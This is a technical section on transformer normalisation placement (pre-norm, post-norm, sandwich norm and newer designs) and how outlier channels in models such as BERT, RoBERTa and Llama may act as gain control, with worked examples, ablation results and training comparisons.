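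## Pre-norm, post-norm and sandwich placement compared

Most of the trained models discussed so far use pre-norm. Moving the normalisation layer changes how large an outlier can become, and whether the outlier shrinks the stored vector or only a copy. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, observe that blocks receive normalised input in both pre-norm and post-norm, so the two differ only in how they treat the residual path.

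### One outlier in each layout

Consider a vector of 768 entries, the width of BERT-base, with an outlier of 20 and all other coordinates of size 1. Suppose an early block has written the outlier and later blocks write nothing. The table follows the vector through three RMSNorm layers. The outlier's channel has a learned scale γ, and all other channels have a scale of 1.

| Vector | Outlier | Other coordinates |
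|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm, stored in the stream | 20 | 1 |
| Pre-norm, copy that each block reads, γ = 1 | 16.2 | 0.81 |
| Pre-norm, copy that each block reads, γ = 1.5 | 24.3 | 0.81 |
| Post-norm, after any layer, γ = 1 | 16.2 | 0.81 |
| Post-norm, after layer 1, γ = 1.5 | 24.3 | 0.81 |
| Post-norm, after layer 2, γ = 1.5 | 30.5 | 0.68 |
| Post-norm, after layer 3, γ = 1.5 | 35.4 | 0.52 |

In pre-norm, normalisation never changes the stored vector. Each block reads a normalised copy in which the other coordinates have shrunk to 0.81. A γ of 1.5 enlarges the outlier in that copy but does not affect the next denominator. If a late block writes −20 into the outlier's channel, the gain returns to 1 and the other stored coordinates are intact. Chen and colleagues, in their work on gradient sinks, reason that very large residual vectors have a limited direct role in pre-norm blocks because the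 blocks read normalised input. This is true of a vector that is large in every coordinate, but a single large coordinate still shrinks the others in the copy.

In practice, blocks add to the residual stream, and the ordinary coordinates of a pre-norm stream usually grow with depth. If they grew from 1 to 4 while the outlier stayed at 20, the shrinkage would fall from 19% to 1.5%. For an outlier to set the gain throughout a pre-norm network, it must therefore start out very large or keep growing.

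In post-norm, the first normalisation shrinks the stored coordinates themselves. With γ = 1, the vector then has a root mean square of 1 and later layers leave it unchanged. With an outlier γ of 1.5, the ratio of the outlier to the other coordinates grows by half at every layer, and the others fall to 0.81, 0.68 and 0.52. Just after a normalisation, the outlier cannot exceed √768 × 1.5, or about 41.6, but the others keep shrinking towards zero. With an outlier γ of 0.5, the others would recover from 0.81 to 0.94 and 0.98. In post-norm, γ therefore determines whether the other coordinates shrink or recover across layers, whereas in pre-norm it changes only one block's input.

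The shrinkage in post-norm lasts only while the outlier keeps its share of the vector. If a block cancelled the outlier, the next normalisation would bring the other coordinates back to size 1. Because this would happen at every token, any difference in strength between tokens would be lost, whereas a pre-norm stream would keep it.

In post-norm, each block's output also tends to shrink an outlier relative to the other coordinates. If each block adds uncorrelated values as large as the ordinary coordinates, those coordinates grow by a factor of √2 before the next normalization, and the outlier's ratio to them falls by the same factor. To preserve the ratio, either the blocks must keep adding to the outlier coordinate or its γ must be about 1.4 times that of the other channels.

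Sandwich norm keeps the unnormalised stream of pre-norm and adds a second normalisation at the block's output:

x ← x + Norm(F(Norm(x))).

With all scales at 1, no block can write more than √d into one channel, which is 27.7 in this example. A much larger outlier needs many blocks writing with the same sign, or a large output scale on that channel. Writing an outlier also shrinks what the block writes to the other channels. If a block with 4,096 channels computes 1,000 in one channel and values of size 1 in the rest, the output normalisation turns them into 63.9 and 0.064.

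### Outlier channels in BERT and RoBERTa

Most of the evidence about outliers in trained post-norm models comes from studies of BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by predicting hidden words in a text. These studies date from 2020 to 2022, and the models are small by current standards.

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, ran 20,000 sentences through BERT-base and RoBERTa-base and found outliers in fixed channels. In BERT-base, channel 557 held the lowest value in 96.6% of token vectors. In RoBERTa-base, channel 588 held the highest value in every vector, and channel 77 held the lowest in 88%.

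Their similarity measurements allow a rough estimate of that gain. The average cosine similarity between randomly chosen tokens exceeded 0.5 in RoBERTa from the first layer onwards, but dropped close to zero when they set the outlier channels to zero. If two vectors share an outlier and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity equals r², the outlier's share of the squared length. The outliers in RoBERTa would then hold more than half of the squared length, and by the formula √(1 − r²) they would reduce the other coordinates to less than 71% of their size without the outliers. The measurement applies to the vector after γ and β but before the next block adds its output, so the next denominator could differ. Still, the estimated reduction is larger than the estimates for ordinary tokens in Llama 2 7B and Qwen3-Next.

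Luo, Kulmizev and Mao looked for an explanation of the outliers in the learned parameters γ and β. In BERT, channel 557 had the largest γ of all 768 channels in the first normalisation of each of the first three layers, and one of the six largest up to layer 10. In RoBERTa, channel 588 had one of the two largest offsets β in the first normalisation of every layer. They propose that the outliers begin in the positional embeddings, the learned vectors that encode each token's position, and that γ and β then spread them to all tokens and layers.

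The evidence that outliers come from positional embeddings is weak. When RoBERTa-base was trained from scratch with and without positional embeddings, outliers appeared only in the version with them. But the version without them had a perplexity of 354, compared with 4.3, so it may have learned too little to develop outliers. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) zeroed the relevant entries of BERT's input embeddings and found that the outliers still appeared. Llama models also have outliers, although they encode position by rotating queries and keys rather than by adding positional embeddings to the residual stream.

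Kovaleva and colleagues also report γ for another copy of BERT-base, whose outliers are in channels 308 and 381. They note that the outlier positions differ between copies of the model from different repositories. The table covers the second of the two normalisations in each layer.

| Layers | Average γ | γ on channel 308 | γ on channel 381 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.76 to 0.87 | 0.34 to 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.55 |
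| 8 to 11 | 0.80 to 0.83 | 1.16 to 1.67 | 0.19 to 0.34 |
| 12 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

In layers 8 to 11, the γ on channel 308 is 1.4 to 2.0 times the average. As in the example with γ = 1.5, this would be enough to maintain an outlier against new writes of moderate size. Elsewhere γ reduces both channels relative to the others, so the blocks, the offsets or the other normalisation must keep their values large. Channel 381 combines large values with a small γ, as we would expect from a channel that mainly raises the denominator. In post-norm, however, a small γ also removes most of the outlier from the stream. The other channels then stay shrunk for one block, until the next normalisation largely restores their scale, unless something writes the outlier again. The small γ could equally be there to protect the next block from an unwanted large value, just as in pre-norm.

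### What the BERT ablations can separate

To test whether these channels matter, Kovaleva and colleagues set γ and β to zero on the outlier channels in every layer. For the two channels in BERT-base, this changes 48 parameters out of 110 million, yet the prediction loss rose from 2.30 to 4.53. In RoBERTa it rose from 1.99 to 7.85. Disabling the same number of random channels left the loss at 2.31 in BERT-base and 2.00 in RoBERTa. Disabling the 24 largest values of γ in BERT-base, together with their offsets, raised the loss only to 2.74.

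Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) replicated this in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*. When they disabled the 48 parameters, BERT-base's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 58.4% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Outlier size correlated with a token's frequency in the training data. Without the outliers, BERT predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often, the reverse of what Macocco and colleagues saw when they removed last-layer outliers from newer models. BERT's attention heads also lost their usual vertical pattern, in which many tokens attend to the same special tokens or punctuation marks.

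These ablations confound the outlier's direct contribution with the change in gain. As Puccetti and colleagues note, zeroing γ and β on a channel is equivalent to zeroing that coordinate of the layer's output. The consequences follow in order:

1. The edited LayerNorm keeps its original denominator, because γ and β act after the division.
2. The next block reads a vector without the outlier, but with the other coordinates at their usual size. Up to this point the ablation is a held-denominator test.
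3. The next LayerNorm finds a smaller denominator, so the other coordinates come out larger.

The edit covers every layer, so the final loss reflects both effects. Ablating only the last layer comes closer to isolating the direct contribution, and Kovaleva and colleagues found that this hardly disrupted BERT. But the last layer's γ on channel 308 is the smallest of all 768, so ablating it removed little. The vertical attention pattern could have disappeared either because heads read the outlier channels directly or because the other coordinates had the wrong scale.

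Their fine-tuning experiment shows that BERT can easily adapt to losing both outlier channels. Disabling them after fine-tuning on MNLI lowered accuracy by 27.9 points, while disabling them before fine-tuning lowered it by only 1.4 points. The severe damage therefore occurs because the network is tuned to its outliers, and the tasks themselves do not seem to need them.

Kovaleva and colleagues tried a similar ablation on GPT-2, which uses pre-norm, by zeroing the feed-forward weights that write to a channel. Doing this to one channel raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, though doing it to six multiplied the perplexity by more than 300. They attribute the milder effect of a single channel to GPT-2's larger size. Their edit was also weaker than the one in BERT, because the embeddings and attention blocks could still write to the channel. For both reasons, the difference between the two models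 is poor evidence about the effect of norm placement.

### Training the same model with different placements

Sun and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of pre-norm with sandwich norm. They used the same 7-billion-parameter setup as in their gating and DyT experiments and changed only the normalisation. The second sandwich variant applies input normalisation only to the queries and keys. The last column gives the share of attention heads with an attention sink.

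| Placement | Largest activation | Perplexity | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 3,818 | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| Sandwich norm | 520 | 9.8 | 44.7% |
| Sandwich norm, queries and keys only | 92 | 10.0 | 42.0% |

Models with either sandwich variant predicted text at least as well as pre-norm models, with far smaller outliers. Sun and colleagues treat this as part of their evidence that massive activations are a by-product of pre-norm. They also infer from the last variant that networks create outliers mainly to influence queries and keys. That inference is less secure, because the variant also removes the shared denominator through which an outlier could rescale everything else that attention reads. Under the gain-control hypothesis, removing that denominator should also shrink the outliers.

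A peak of 520 may still affect the gain, even though it is seven times smaller. The models have 4,096 channels and 64 blocks. If the output scales were 1 and the blocks' writes were unrelated, the ordinary coordinates would have a size of about 5.7 halfway through the network. An outlier of 520 would shrink them by 43%, and one of 92 by 3%. These figures apply only to tokens with such peaks, and the true coordinate sizes could be quite different.

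According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, some released models also use sandwich norm, including Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. As mentioned earlier, peaks in the Gemma models grow gradually, as we would expect if each block can add only a limited amount. But peaks also grow gradually in Qwen3.5, and its close relative Qwen3-Next uses pre-norm, so norm placement may not be the cause.

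Kim and colleagues, who call the sandwich layout Peri-LN, compared the three placements at three model sizes. They trained every model on 30 billion tokens with five random seeds and used a lower learning rate for post-norm. The table gives the average evaluation loss, excluding runs that diverged.

| Parameters | Post-norm | Pre-norm | Sandwich norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 7.46 | 3.43 | 3.34 |
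| 1.5 billion | 5.38 | 3.29 | 3.18 |
| 3.2 billion | 4.43 | 3.20 | 3.11 |

Sandwich norm had the lowest loss at every size, and its benchmark scores varied less than half as much between seeds as pre-norm's did. The post-norm models trained so badly that we can infer little from their activations about how a well-trained post-norm model would behave.

During training, the variance of the hidden vector came to grow roughly exponentially with depth in pre-norm and roughly linearly in sandwich norm, while staying nearly constant in post-norm. Kim and colleagues connect the exponential growth with massive activations, but variance measures the size of the whole vector. If all coordinates grow by the same factor, the gain relative to a vector without outliers does not change. Their results explain how pre-norm allows very large values, but they don't show how much of each vector's length comes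 from the outliers.

They also offer a reason why sandwich norm might discourage extreme values during training. In pre-norm, large hidden activations enlarge the gradient on the last feed-forward weight matrix. In sandwich norm, the output normalisation divides this gradient by the length of the block's output, which tends to grow with the hidden activations, so the gradient stays bounded. When they fixed the output scale γ at 1, gradient spikes were still rarer and the loss was still lower than in pre-norm, though learning γ helped slightly more.

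He and colleagues found outliers in post-norm models as well as pre-norm ones. This does not conflict with the view that massive activations are specific to pre-norm, because that view rests on the largest absolute value, which Sun and colleagues recorded and which post-norm limits. He and colleagues used kurtosis, which ignores absolute size and depends on how unequal the channels are. One channel can hold nearly all of a post-norm vector's length even though no value exceeds √d times its γ. Inequality between channels matters more for gain control than absolute size does, and post-norm does not prevent it.

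### New post-norm designs

Several teams returned to post-norm in 2026, mainly to train deeper networks. Chen and Wei trace the difficulty with ordinary post-norm to the gradient on the residual path. When a block's output is about as large as the stream, each normalisation multiplies this gradient by roughly 1/√2. After L blocks the factor is 2^(−L/2), or about 1/4,000 for the 24 blocks of BERT-base. Their design, KEEL, uses

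x ← Norm(αx + F(Norm(x))), with α = L.

The factor per block becomes α/√(α² + 1), and the product over all L blocks approaches 1 as L grows. The KEEL paper describes training models with more than 1,000 layers and reports better results than pre-norm at every depth from 64 to 1,024 layers.

In such a network, a single block of ordinary output size could hardly create an outlier, because each block's output is small compared with αx. But KEEL retains a separate γ for each channel on the residual path, and even slight differences between them compound over many layers. If one channel's γ were 1% above the rest in all 1,000 layers, its ratio to the other channels would grow about 21,000-fold without new writes. Whether training produces such a pattern is unknown, since Chen and Wei focused on stability and performance.

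*SpanNorm* (2026) combines features of pre-norm and post-norm and also reports better results than existing placements. In *KiteNorm*, Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026) compared each method at its best learning rate and found that the earlier ones did not beat strong pre-norm baselines. Chen and Wei's results include a comparison at a high learning rate where pre-norm was unstable, which may explain part of the disagreement.

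KiteNorm is the most relevant of these designs to gain control because it restrains the variance of the hidden vector during training. It does this because the gradient shrinks as the LayerNorm denominator grows. An outlier large enough to affect the gain also raises the variance, so KiteNorm should discourage such outliers. Even so, KiteNorm models with up to 1.3 billion parameters trained more stably and outperformed the leading alternatives. This suggests that a post-norm model can do well without large denominators, but confirming that KiteNorm reduces outliers would require measuring individual channels.

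### Attention residuals

Attention residuals replace the running sum of block outputs with a weighted average. Before each block, the network averages the initial vector and all earlier block outputs, using softmax weights that can differ between tokens. The network can therefore reduce an outlier by giving less weight to the output that contains it, without needing a later block to cancel it, but this also reduces everything else in that output.

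Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, converted released language models to this design by training them further. In the original Llama 3.2 1B, the average kurtosis was about 3, the value for normally distributed numbers, and the largest activation was below 5. After conversion, kurtosis exceeded 100 in the first layer and stayed between 50 and 70 in later ones, and the largest activation reached 28. The baseline values are surprisingly low. Other researchers found massive activations of several hundred in larger Llama models, so the measurements may not be comparable.

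The authors attribute the outliers to "dual normalization", but the second normalisation is the softmax over depth. It has no denominator of the LayerNorm kind, so the result is not evidence that adding a LayerNorm or RMSNorm enlarges outliers. Their explanation is that a softmax must always distribute its full weight, even when no token or layer has anything useful to contribute. They tested a modified softmax that can leave some of the weight unassigned:

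| Llama 3.2 1B with attention residuals | Average kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 91.7 | 84.4 | 8.98 | 30.19 |
| Modified softmax over tokens | 3.1 | 13.8 | 9.07 | 10.42 |
| Modified softmax over tokens and layers | 3.0 | 12.5 | 9.00 | 9.36 |

Changing the softmax over tokens removed nearly all the excess kurtosis, even though the ordinary softmax over layers stayed. Depth mixing may have made the outliers worse, but they seem to depend mainly on attention always having to contribute something. Gated attention, which also lets heads contribute little, had a similar effect in earlier experiments.

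### How placement affects interference

No placement allows a common gain to improve the ratio of signal to interference within the vector it multiplies. Placement does change how much a block's new output counts against what the stream already holds. Suppose the outlier produces a gain of 0.5, and a linear block without biases would write features of size 0.4 after reading features of size 1. Leaving aside the outlier's direct contribution, we get:

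| Layout | Stored features | New output | Ratio of new to stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outlier | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pre-norm with outlier | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Post-norm with outlier | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Sandwich norm with outlier | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In pre-norm, the outlier weakens the block's output but leaves the stored features at full size. If the output were mostly interference, halving it from 0.4 to 0.2 would raise the signal-to-interference ratio of a stored feature of strength 1 from 2.5 to 5. An outlier could therefore protect stored information at tokens where further processing adds mainly noise. It would weaken useful new features just as much, so the benefit depends on the outlier being larger at those tokens than at others, since a constant outlier would do no more than smaller output weights.

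In post-norm with a linear block, the stored features and the new output shrink together, so this protection disappears. Real blocks are not exactly linear, so the two can shrink by different amounts. The feed-forward blocks of Llama-style models respond roughly quadratically to their input, which would make the new output shrink faster than the stored features. BERT's blocks have biases, whose contribution to the output does not shrink.

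In sandwich norm, the output normalisation restores the new output to its usual size. The outlier can then affect the balance only by changing the output's direction, for example through a threshold or the attention softmax. A network therefore gains less from a large outlier, which is consistent with the smaller peaks that Sun and colleagues found. Smaller peaks would also follow from the limit on what each block can write, and none of these training comparisons measured interference between features.
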